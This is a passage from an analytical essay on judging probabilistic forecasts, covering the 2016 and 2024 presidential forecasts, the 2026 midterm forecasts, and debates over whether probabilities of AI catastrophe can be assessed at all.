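| Princeton, final post | 7 percent | 0.86 | 2.66 | 4 to 1 |
| HuffPost | 2 percent | 0.96 | 3.91 | 14 to 1 |
| Princeton, usual figure | 1 percent | 0.98 | 4.61 | 29 to 1 |

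All of these scores are much worse than the 0.25 that anyone could have got by saying 50 percent. FiveThirtyEight's number was almost the same as A's 30 percent, and HuffPost's was almost the same as B's 2 percent, so Trump's win favoured FiveThirtyEight over HuffPost about as strongly as the government's fall favoured A over B. The outcome hardly separates FiveThirtyEight from the New York Times, and how badly it counts against Wang depends on which of his two numbers the critic uses.

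### What critics meant by "wrong"

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *2016 election polls were generally correct* called it "utterly wrong" to have given Clinton a 71 to 99 percent chance of winning. That judgment treats every probability above 50 percent as the same prediction. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* first counted how many states each forecaster had called correctly. Wang, one of the most overconfident forecasters, came first with 46 states and the District of Columbia, while FiveThirtyEight got 45. BuzzFeed News acknowledged that the count ignored the difference between odds of 51 and 99 percent.

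The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, criticized the polls rather than the forecasts. The day after the vote, it said that "the polls clearly got it wrong this time" (AAPOR 2016). A poll estimates shares of the vote, so its error can be measured in points. In the association's later review, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) found that the national polls were among the most accurate since 1936, giving Clinton a lead of 3.2 points, only about a point too high. The serious errors were in state polls, especially in the Upper Midwest. But a bad poll doesn't make a probability based on it bad, because the forecaster is supposed to allow for polling errors.

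Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016) compared the forecasts by working out how many states each site should have expected to miss, given its own probabilities. By its count, FiveThirtyEight and Princeton each missed five. Five was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities, but near the top of the plausible range under Princeton's. The state results are better evidence than the presidential result alone, although misses in similar states aren't independent.

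Before anyone voted, the law professor Paul Campos complained that there was no way to validate the forecasts' percentages, because fewer than ten past elections had anything like as much polling data. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed this complaint on his blog (Gelman 2016). Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood have since studied how serious the shortage of comparable elections is.

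### The forecasters' defence

In the Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017), Silver said that a 30 percent chance is "a pretty likely occurrence", and that his model had done well by giving Trump better odds than almost anyone else. The first point is true but does little to defend his forecast, because HuffPost could equally say that events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The likelihood ratios support the second point, which compares his model with its rivals.

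The defence also relies on calibration. In 2019 FiveThirtyEight published comparisons of its past forecasts in politics and sport with the results, and reported that they were well calibrated. This is evidence that events the site gives a 30 percent chance generally happen about 30 percent of the time. It is weaker evidence about its presidential election forecasts, because most of the forecasts it compared were not for presidential elections.

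Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) argued that someone who gives the favourite a 70 percent chance in each of ten elections should be wrong three times, and that being right every time would show the 70 percent was wrong. This is roughly right but too strict. If 70 percent is correct and the elections are independent, exactly three favourites lose only 27 percent of the time, and all ten win about 3 percent of the time.

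The forecasting site Votamatic (2016) defended forecasters in general, arguing that no reasonable model based on the polls could have predicted a Trump victory. FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less than its rivals did, which moved Clinton's chance closer to 50 percent, but it didn't read them as any better for Trump. Wang had similarly said before the vote that FiveThirtyEight was biased against whoever was ahead.

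FiveThirtyEight gave Mitt Romney only a 9 percent chance in 2012, so it didn't automatically keep its forecasts close to even. If it had, its 2016 forecast would deserve little credit, since someone who always says 50 percent would have beaten it that year. Deciding how far to trust the polls is part of a forecaster's job, and two people who expect the same result can still disagree about how surprising the opposite result would be.

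### How shared polling errors lower a 98 percent forecast

HuffPost and Princeton were nearly certain mainly because they gave too little probability to an error that would affect many states in the same direction. To see why this matters, suppose a candidate will lose the election only by losing all three of the remaining close states, and has a 27 percent chance of losing each. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is

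0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.02

and the candidate has a 98 percent chance of winning. If the polls in all three states are off by exactly the same amount, and the candidate's position is the same in each, the candidate loses either all of them or none. The chance of winning is then 73 percent. Between these extremes, if the errors follow a bell curve and half of their variance is shared, it is 92 percent. The forecast for each state is the same in all three cases.

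Chance's *Epic Fail?* applies this to FiveThirtyEight's own numbers. The site had given Trump chances of 21.1, 23 and 16.5 percent in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, though not necessarily in that order. Multiplying these makes the forecast look terrible, because it gives him a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three, but this method assumes the states' results were independent, which FiveThirtyEight did not. If the errors had been completely shared, the chance could have been as high as 16.5 percent, or about 1 in 6. Another objection in the article is that judging a forecaster by these three states means picking out the weakest forecasts after the event.

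Polls in similar states can miss in the same direction for ordinary reasons. Kennedy and colleagues found that graduates were more likely both to answer polls and to support Clinton, and that many state polls didn't correct for having too many graduates in their samples. Many voters also made up their minds in the last week, and those in Wisconsin favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. More polls of the same kind wouldn't have fixed either problem.

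People often say that the near-certain forecasters treated the states as independent, but that isn't quite right. HuffPost's simulations made states vary together in the way their votes had from 1932 to 2012. To allow for the polls as a whole being off, though, HuffPost used only the uncertainty in its average of national polls, with some allowance for undecided voters. An average of many polls can look very precise even when all of them have the same fault. HuffPost also gave a range for Clinton's lead in each state that was meant to contain the result 19 times out of 20:

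| State | Clinton's predicted lead | Margin of error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | Trump |
| Wisconsin | 6.2 points | 4.8 points | Trump |
| Michigan | 6.7 points | 5.5 points | Trump |

All three results fell outside the range, and all on the same side.

Wang did include a shared error. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explains that he first worked out how far all the polls would have to move towards Trump to produce a tie. Two days before the vote, this was 2.6 points. Clinton's chance of winning was then the chance that the polls weren't off by that much in her favour. He assumed a typical error of 0.8 points, and used a curve that gives large errors more probability than a bell curve does. Putting other values into the same formula gives

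| Typical shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 98 percent |
| 1.1 points | 95 percent |
| 2 points | 86 percent |
| 3 points | 78 percent |
| 5 points | 68 percent |

Almost the whole disagreement between Wang and Silver could have come from this one number. Wang called choosing it "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". After an exchange with a critic, he accepted that 1.1 points was more reasonable but didn't want to change the calculation so close to the vote. He thought a 5-point error against the leader had no precedent in the data.

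His evidence for a small error was that the error had averaged 0.6 points over the last six presidential elections. Six elections are too few to rule out occasional larger errors. If the polls miss by 3 points or more in one election out of ten, there is a 53 percent chance that six elections in a row will contain no such miss.

On 5 November, before the vote, Silver tweeted that a 98 or 99 percent chance for Clinton was "not defensible based on the empirical evidence" (quoted in Progress Pond, 2016). Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math* notes that FiveThirtyEight had also warned readers about correlated polling errors. The polls had clearly underestimated the Democratic candidates in 2000 and 2012, which was evidence that such errors occur. Silver's criticism would have been just as good if Clinton had won, although HuffPost would then have scored better than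 FiveThirtyEight.

Even people who know about the problem can easily make this mistake. Gelman and a colleague had allowed for correlated errors between states, but ignored the correlation in the early-voting figures they used to update their forecast. Gelman (2016), in *Election forecasting updating error*, admits that this gave them "illusory precision".

### Whether FiveThirtyEight's forecast moved too much

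Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, made a different criticism, that FiveThirtyEight's probabilities had swung too much during the campaign to be sound forecasts. Someone can also make this criticism before knowing the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster says that Clinton has an 80 percent chance but expects to say 65 percent next month. A trader could charge 80 cents now for a ticket that pays $1 if she wins, buy it back for 65 cents next month, and expect to make 15 cents whoever wins. As with A's forecast before the budget vote, a forecaster who expects the number to move in a particular direction should move it now. The forecast can still move when there is news, as long as the forecaster couldn't have predicted which way.

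There is also a limit to how much movement a coherent forecaster can expect. Someone who says p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). News reduces this expected penalty on average, and the average reduction equals the average squared change in the forecast. So over the whole campaign,

expected total of squared changes = expected penalty at the start − expected penalty on the last day

Silver said that Clinton's chance had gone back and forth between about 60 and 80 percent, and that these weren't huge swings. Suppose, as a simplification, that a forecast starts at 60 percent, rises to 80 and falls back to 60 twice, and ends at 71. The squared changes are 0.04 for each of the four swings and 0.012 for the last move, for a total of about 0.17. The expected penalty is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.206 at 71. If the forecaster had expected to be about that uncertain on the last day, the expected movement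 was the difference between these penalties, 0.034. The forecast moved about five times as much. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of this much movement was at most one in five.

That would be a weak reason for suspicion. The critic also has to choose the comparison dates, such as the first of each month, before seeing the graph, because measuring from each peak to the next low point makes any forecast look too jumpy.

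Taleb's remedy was to keep the forecast closer to 50 percent while a lot could still change. Suppose a candidate is 4 points ahead in August. If the final margin typically differs from the August lead by 4 points, the candidate has an 84 percent chance of winning. If it typically differs by 10 points, the chance is only 66 percent. A forecaster who assumes 4 points when the right figure is 10 will be too confident in August and will have to make large changes when the polls move.

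Silver replied that the polls had moved because of real news, such as the FBI director's letter about Clinton roughly ten days before the vote. He also pointed out that her lead could fall from 7 points to 3 if one voter in 50 switched sides, and that the 2016 race was about as volatile as the average since 1972. These points show that a forecast can reasonably move a lot, but not that FiveThirtyEight had allowed for enough movement. If such volatility is normal, the summer forecasts should already have allowed for it.

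Besides its forecast, FiveThirtyEight published a "now-cast", the chance that Clinton would win if the election were held that day. The now-cast can swing freely without being incoherent, because it answers a different question every day. For the forecast, the important question is whether large moves tended to reverse. Wang suspected that they might, because FiveThirtyEight used national polls to update its estimates for states with few recent polls of their own, and he compared the risk to oversteering a boat. Testing this properly would take many campaigns.

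### Whether the public should see such forecasts

Natalie Jackson, who ran HuffPost's forecast, at first blamed the polls. Just after the election, she wrote in HuffPost that the model's structure wasn't the problem, although she conceded that Silver had been right about the possibility of systematic errors. By 2020 she was more critical of her own choices. She explained in an article for the Center for Politics that she had resisted adding sources of error that seemed subjective, and had made the forecast more certain as election day approached. The forecast rose from 84 percent in early October to 98 percent, even though some polls showed the race getting closer. She concluded that forecasters who refuse to use any subjective judgment will underestimate error.

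She also concluded that marketing such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice". Nobody knows how to measure all the uncertainty in the polls, and the models that try are too complicated for most readers to judge. This objection doesn't depend on any particular number being wrong, since a sound forecast of 90 percent could still do harm if readers thought the result was settled and didn't vote.

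In experiments that Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes published in 2020, people who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain about the result than people who saw the projected share of the vote, and many confused the two numbers. In Farah's forecast, for example, an expected 52 percent of the vote went with an 84 percent chance of winning, so a reader who mistakes the 84 for a vote share will expect a landslide. The researchers also ran a game in which voting cost money, and participants were less willing to pay for a vote when the probabilities made the result look more certain.

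These experiments support Jackson's worry, but they don't show that forecasts changed the result in 2016. Choosing whether to spend a small sum in a game is different from choosing whether to vote for president, and Kennedy and colleagues described the effect on turnout as unknown. Instead of giving up forecasts, forecasters might reduce the confusion between the two numbers by showing the expected vote and its range alongside the probability.

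### The near-even forecasts of 2024

There was much less to argue about in 2024, when the forecast was almost even. Silver (2024), who had by then left FiveThirtyEight and taken his model with him, ran 80,000 simulations of the contest between Trump and Kamala Harris. Harris did not win in 39,988 of them, or 49.985 percent. Of those, 270 were ties in the electoral vote, which the House of Representatives would probably have decided in Trump's favor.

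Trump won, and Silver's 50 percent forecast got a Brier score of 0.25, as any 50 percent forecast does. The result is almost no evidence of how his forecast compares with its rivals. It would favour a forecaster who gave Trump 55 percent over Silver by only 1.1 to 1.

The individual states are more informative. Trump won all seven states that both campaigns had treated as close. Suppose two forecasters had each given him a 50 percent chance in every one. The first, who thought the polling errors were independent, would have put his chance of winning all seven at 1 in 128. The second, who thought half of the variance in those errors was shared, would have put it at 1 in 8. The sweep therefore favours the second forecaster by 16 to 1. But few readers could have seen this difference beforehand, because it shows up only when forecasters publish probabilities for combinations of states as well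 as for each state.

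## Comparing election forecasters: the 2026 midterms and the shortage of elections

Trump's win in 2016 counted heavily against forecasters who had given him a 1 or 2 percent chance, but serious forecasts of the same election are usually much closer together. It takes many elections to tell which of two similar forecasters is better, and the United States elects a president only every four years. The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long we would have to wait in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*.

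### How long it takes to beat a coin

Their first test compares a forecaster with a pundit who picks each winner by tossing a coin, and it counts only correct calls. They assume that the forecaster has the same chance of being right every time, that the coin tosses are independent of the forecasts, and that elections are independent of one another. Conditions in real elections are less favorable, so it would take longer to tell the forecaster from the pundit.

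Suppose a forecaster is right 75 percent of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, and a rival is right half the time. After one election, the forecaster is ahead with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent, behind with probability 12.5 percent, and otherwise level. The forecaster's chance of being ahead doesn't pass 95 percent until after 24 elections, which take 96 years at one every four years.

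| Forecaster's share of correct calls | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 6 | 24 |
| 85 percent | 12 | 48 |
| 75 percent | 24 | 96 |
| 65 percent | 65 | 260 |
| 55 percent | 559 | 2,236 |

The second test uses probabilities and assumes that the favourite has an 89 percent chance in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. An "oracle" always forecasts 89 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of a better average Brier score, the oracle needs seven elections against a rival who always forecasts 50 percent, and 2,588 years of elections against one who always forecasts 85 percent.

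The second figure is so large because a forecast of 89 percent scores better on average than one of 85 percent only if favourites win more than 87 percent of the elections, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The oracle's forecast of 89 percent is only 2 points above that threshold. After 100 elections, the standard error of the observed frequency is still 3.1 points. It takes about 650 elections to reduce the standard error to 1.2 points, which makes a shortfall of 2 points sufficiently unlikely.

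Grimmer and colleagues say they got identical results with absolute error, but this conflicts with their formula. Average absolute error is lower for the oracle's 89 percent than for 85 percent whenever favourites win more than half the elections, so the oracle would have a 97 percent chance of leading after three elections. But someone who always said 100 percent would overtake the oracle just as quickly, so absolute error isn't a better test.

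### Why fifty states add so little

Each presidential election also produces a result in every state, which looks like fifty tests instead of one. To show why it isn't, Grimmer and colleagues score each state call as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Here σ² is the variance of a single call, and ρ is the correlation between any two calls in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. The same correction applies to batches of related forecasts. If ρ is 0.2, fifty states provide as much information per election as about 4.6 independent ones. Forecasting 3,000 counties instead would raise that only to 5.

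Even this is too generous, because it treats every state as equally hard to call, when states like Wyoming are easy. The national winner also depends mostly on a few large, close states. A forecaster can therefore have a better average score across the states than a rival and still be worse at forecasting who becomes president.

Grimmer and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, reran that election for up to 4,000 simulated years, and measured how long it took to tell the true model from its rivals. Telling it from the Economist's model took 21 elections, or 84 years, using Brier scores for the states, and 302 elections using squared errors in the electoral vote. Scoring the states separately shortens the wait considerably, but 84 years is still too long to help anyone choose between forecasts of the next election.

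### Gelman's reply

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman agrees that results alone can't rank good forecasters, but he thinks it is an overstatement to say we are decades or more from knowing whether forecasts beat a coin flip. He mainly objects that Grimmer and colleagues counted only who won, whereas forecasters also predict the margin. Using a coin flip to forecast a landslide like 1984 would have been clearly unreasonable.

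Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 58 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who knows only that presidential elections tend to be fairly close expects 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5. The candidate gets 57. The win favours the forecaster by 2 to 1, because the forecast made a win almost certain and the other person gave it a 50 percent chance, but the vote share favours the forecaster by about 6 to 1. After three elections like this, the wins would favour the forecaster by 8 to 1 and the vote shares by about 200 to 1.

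Grimmer and colleagues replied that if someone had started forecasting in 1980 and called 85 percent of elections correctly, we could distinguish them from a coin-flipper only in 2028. That calculation still counts only whether the forecaster picked the winner, so it doesn't answer Gelman's point. Their better argument is that a fair comparison would use a smarter pundit, who knows which elections are obvious and would be harder to beat. In the same exchange, the forecaster G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested one who expects each state to vote as it did last time.

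Vote shares are much less useful for ranking forecasters who expect nearly the same result. Gelman concedes that after excluding bad forecasts, such as the one that gave Clinton a 99 percent chance of winning, it is "pretty much impossible" to choose among the reasonable ones by their results. So he and Grimmer's team disagree about whether forecasts have proved better than guessing, but they agree that we can't say which is best.

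Congressional elections every two years fill all 435 House seats and about a third of the 100 Senate seats. They provide much more data than presidential elections, and that data is directly relevant to judging forecasts of Congress. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that it helps much in judging presidential forecasts, since a model that works in one setting can fail in another. The variance formula also still applies, because all the races happen on the same night and the polls can miss in the same direction in most of them.

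### The forecasts of November 2026

The Democrats won both chambers in the midterms of 3 November 2026. By early December they had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*, with runoffs pending for two seats in Louisiana. They also won 56 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

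*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities from Morris's new site, FiftyPlusOne, and its competitors, including Nate Silver's current site, Silver Bulletin. CNN analyst Harry Enten's figures come from *Analyst Gives Democrats 92% Chance of Winning House, 71% of Taking Senate* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

| Forecast | Democrats win Senate | Brier score | Democrats win House | Brier score |
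|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 82 percent | 0.032 | 96 percent | 0.002 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 79 percent | 0.044 | 98 percent | 0.000 |
| Polymarket | 76 percent | 0.058 | 94.5 percent | 0.003 |
| Kalshi | 75.5 percent | 0.060 | 94 percent | 0.004 |
| CNN (Enten) | 71 percent | 0.084 | 92 percent | 0.006 |
| The Economist | 52 percent | 0.230 | about 93 percent | 0.005 |

Reports differ by a point or two. The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Drops Final Forecast With Brutal News for Trump*, for example, puts Silver's Senate figure at 80 percent. These differences don't affect anything below.

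The Senate result favours Silver Bulletin's forecast over The Economist's by a likelihood ratio of only 82/52, or 1.6 to 1, even though The Economist's penalty is seven times as large. Someone who had trusted the two equally before the vote should now give Silver Bulletin 61 percent of the weight. The House result is even weaker evidence. It favours FiftyPlusOne's 98 percent over the lowest figure on Morris's list, Decision Desk HQ's 84 percent, by less than 1.2 to 1.

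The 82 and 79 percent forecasts at the top of the Senate column are practically impossible to separate. If every Senate election had these two forecasts, and 82 percent was right each time, it would take more than 1,000 elections on average for the evidence to favor 82 over 79 by 20 to 1. Senate elections come every two years, so that is over two thousand years. Separating 82 from 52 by the same standard would take about 15 elections, or 30 years.

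### What the seats and votes add

The probability that a party will win control of a chamber does not indicate how large its majority will be. On election day, before counting began, Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, set out some standards for judging the result. He wrote that a Democratic win in the House would be no surprise. The Democrats had won 233 seats in 2006 and 235 in 2018, also midterms under Republican presidents, and he thought they should be disappointed with fewer. But new district boundaries since 2024 had helped the Republicans, perhaps by a dozen seats, so he recommended comparing the Democrats' share of the vote with their share in 2006 and 2018 instead. The forecasts pointed to about 54 percent of the two-party vote for the Democrats, roughly the same as in 2018.

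The Democrats beat both standards easily. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) gives them 56 percent of the national House vote to the Republicans' 42, which is 57 percent of the two-party vote. Fisher published his standards before the result, so he could not have chosen them to make it look impressive or disappointing.

Forecasters who did well at predicting which party would win control did less well at predicting how many seats it would win. Morris wrote after the vote that FiftyPlusOne's median forecast had been 53 Senate seats and about 240 House seats (Strength In Numbers, *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*, 2026). Enten had expected 52 and 237. FiftyPlusOne had the best score for control of the House, but its central forecast was about 20 seats too low.

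Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) compares Silver Bulletin's final polling averages with provisional results in 12 contested Senate races. The polls underestimated the Democrat's margin in all 12, by 4.75 points on average. If each polling average had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 missing in the same direction would have been 1 in 2,048.

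Yet the candidate ahead in the polls won 11 of the 12 races. The exception was South Carolina, where the Republican led by 1 point in the polls but the Democrat won by 4. In 2016 a shared polling error put the eventual loser ahead, but this one mostly understated the winners' margins, so the number of correct calls would barely reflect it.

A shared error of this size also means that the 12 races were far from 12 separate tests. Anyone who gave the Democrats better odds in every race got a better score in 11 of them, whether they had a good reason or were just hopeful. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris on the morning of the vote as expecting 54 Democratic seats if the polls missed as they had in the last two midterms, and 50, one short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years. Control of the Senate therefore depended largely on the direction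 of one national error.

### FiftyPlusOne's ranking

Morris responded to the result by ranking eight forecasters and the prediction markets on six measures, and he put FiftyPlusOne second, behind Silver Bulletin. He acknowledged that very small differences in modelling could have put any of the leading sites first for their House forecasts.

He also wrote that because the Democrats won both chambers, "the higher number was the better one". This is correct about accuracy, but a party activist who always announces certain victory would, like the gambler who said 99 percent, have finished above everyone in the table. The ranking shows who came closest to the outcome in 2026. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August, which gives a more doubtful impression. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did on each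 of those days, so a single result in each chamber decided all 95 comparisons. If the Republicans had kept the Senate, Kalshi would have won all 95 Senate comparisons.

A Brier score of 0 requires forecasts to be certain as well as calibrated, so Morris is wrong to say that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. Perfectly calibrated forecasts of 79 percent would average 0.166, and FiftyPlusOne's Senate score of 0.044 is better than that only because the likelier result happened.

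Scores for individual races are stronger evidence, since forecasters can't do well on hundreds of them just by leaning towards one party. The New York Times analysed such scores and found, as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), that the markets did no better than the forecasters for most of the campaign, but did better close to election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) reports that his site, FiftyPlusOne, had the best race-level scores over the whole campaign. This result deserves more attention than his own ranking because an outside organisation produced it. But it comes from one election with one large national polling error, and FiftyPlusOne had been more optimistic about the Democrats than the markets were.

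Kalshi said that the favourites in its markets had won 98 percent of the races with a declared winner, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*. Like the counts of correctly called states in 2016, this figure ignores how confident each forecast was. The communication researcher Ross Dalke also pointed out that many of the races were easy to predict.

### ElectIt and the big picture

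Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues took nearly the opposite view before the vote. On the site of their model, ElectIt, they tell readers that to prove the model wrong they must look at "the big picture, not any one election or quantity" (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2026, *forecasts for all US House and Senate seats in the 11/3/2026 election*). They recommend checking its calibration over many events.

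Ebanks and colleagues are right that neither party's victory could refute the model, but its forecast of the national vote is a harder test. Given the polls at the time, ElectIt's central forecast gave the Democrats 54 percent of the two-party vote, and they got about 57. If the model had put the standard deviation at 1 point, the probability of a miss of 3 points or more would have been only 1 in 370, and the 2026 election alone would have been a serious problem for it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, such a miss would happen in about a third of elections. Ebanks and colleagues rightly warn people not to judge their central estimates without the stated uncertainty.

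An overall record can also hide opposite errors, as A's did for coalitions and single-party governments. Suppose a model gives 20 Democratic and 20 Republican underdogs a 20 percent chance each, and a national swing carries 8 of the Democrats and none of the Republicans to victory. The model looks perfectly calibrated, because 8 of the 40 won. Checking the parties separately would reveal the problem, but the swing is a single event, so we would need more elections to find out whether the model usually makes that mistake.

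Ebanks and colleagues try to make up for the shortage by using past elections. Their model covers every House and Senate election since 1946, and they checked its uncertainty by using it to forecast each election from earlier ones. This gives them far more elections than any forecaster has published forecasts for, but these retrospective forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number made in advance, because the researchers knew the results when they designed the model.

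### The Economist's post-mortem

In *A post mortem of our election model*, The Economist's data editor, Dan Rosenheck, asks what went wrong. He points out that most competitors had been between 65 and 85 percent, and he doesn't defend the model's 52 percent by saying that it was still above 50. He also examines the seat forecasts. The model had given the Democrats an 8 percent chance of winning 56 or more Senate seats, which he calls respectable. In the House, 260 seats was one more than the top of its 95 percent prediction interval.

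If the model considered results above and below the interval equally likely, it had put the probability of a result that high at about 2.5 percent. That is much more surprising than a Democratic Senate at 52 percent, and better evidence of a problem. It isn't conclusive by itself, because a perfect forecaster's 95 percent intervals also miss one time in 20, and someone comparing many forecasters should expect to find a miss.

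Rosenheck's explanation of how the model worked makes his case more convincing. Most models forecast each race and add up the results, on the assumption that nobody can know in advance which way the polls will err. His starts with the national vote and tries to predict the polls' error. In past elections, whichever party led the national polls had on average ended up with only half the lead they implied, so the model tends to shrink big leads. That approach had helped it in 2022, but in 2026 the party that was ahead did better than its polls.

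A second feature hurt the forecast more at the end of the campaign. When Rosenheck built the model in 2017, he had noticed that the president's party did worse in midterms when more voters were undecided, so he made its expected loss depend on the undecided share. That share was always between 9 and 13 percent at the midterms from 1998 to 2022. Between 11 October and election day in 2026, it fell from 9.4 to 6.9 percent, lower than in any midterm since 1966.

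The model had predicted that about 74 percent of these voters would choose the Democrats, but only 59 percent of those who decided did. The 2.5 points of voters who decided therefore added only about 0.45 points to the Democrats' lead, instead of the predicted 1.2. Because the Democrats had gained less than predicted, the model cut their expected margin by a full point. Their chance of winning the Senate fell from 62 to 52 percent while their polls in individual Senate races were improving.

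When Rosenheck replaced this feature with a fixed midterm penalty for the president's party, the chance rose to 68 percent. He had been worried about the pattern, but felt he couldn't redesign the model two days before the election. In 2016, Wang had also kept a setting he doubted. That restraint makes sense, because a forecaster who changes the model whenever its answer looks odd will end up publishing a hunch. But Rosenheck could have kept the 52 percent and told readers that one questionable assumption had lowered it by 16 points.

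The Democrats' victory favours the 68 percent forecast over the 52 percent forecast by only 1.3 to 1, so it adds little to the case against the undecided-voter term. The better argument is that the term was based on a handful of midterms, and nobody knew whether the pattern continued when fewer than 9 percent of voters were undecided. The low share might have meant only that pollsters had pressed hesitant voters harder to name a party. An auditor could have raised both points in October, and they would have been just as strong if the Republicans had kept the Senate.

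Rosenheck concludes that a model based on the 40-odd congressional elections with polls can easily reflect accidents of those years rather than lasting patterns, and that he should have tested his with extreme inputs. Entering an undecided share of 7 percent at any time since 2017 would have shown how strongly that share affected the forecast. He also considers the "obvious lesson" that nobody can predict polling errors, but he intends to keep trying to predict them.

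## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can be assessed at all

Election forecasters can check their forecasts against a new result every two years. Nobody has yet seen the kind of AI catastrophe that people argue about, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. People still give a probability for such a catastrophe, which they call *p(doom)*, and they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him and also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks. Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The blogger Scott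 Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), starts from the idea that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom. If it bases a restriction on a probability, someone has to be able to explain where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that, and they think all three fail for AI.

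One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with past accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone always has to choose which cases count as similar, known as the reference class, and that this is harder for some events than for others. A different choice of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent, and choosing a reference class for political events is harder. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these indicates whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

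Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

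That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters disagree enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among the forecasting experts. People sometimes trust an unexplained forecast because the forecaster has a good record, but few would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

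They object that these particular numbers lack support, though they allow that this could change. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They repeated their objection in April 2025 in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which says that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". When they republished the original essay in 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the estimates were "no more rigorous" than two years earlier. They also wrote that quantitative forecasts are generally good, and that Narayanan advises a panel that makes such forecasts about AI. They don't dismiss the danger either. Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That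 Revolutionary*.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the 2 percent was well supported when the astronomers announced it, so a speculative risk can have a well-supported probability. The astronomers had a tested way of turning observations into a probability, which AI forecasters lack.

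### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

The claim that track records can't expose exaggeration rests on a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better average score with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's habit.

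The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. About 99 percent of each forecaster's events have a probability of at least 1 percent, and F and G are equally good at forecasting those. One of them will have better luck, though, and that luck outweighs the tiny difference between them on the remaining 1 percent of events. The estimate of a hundred million is too low because it leaves out constant factors, and including them gives about two billion.

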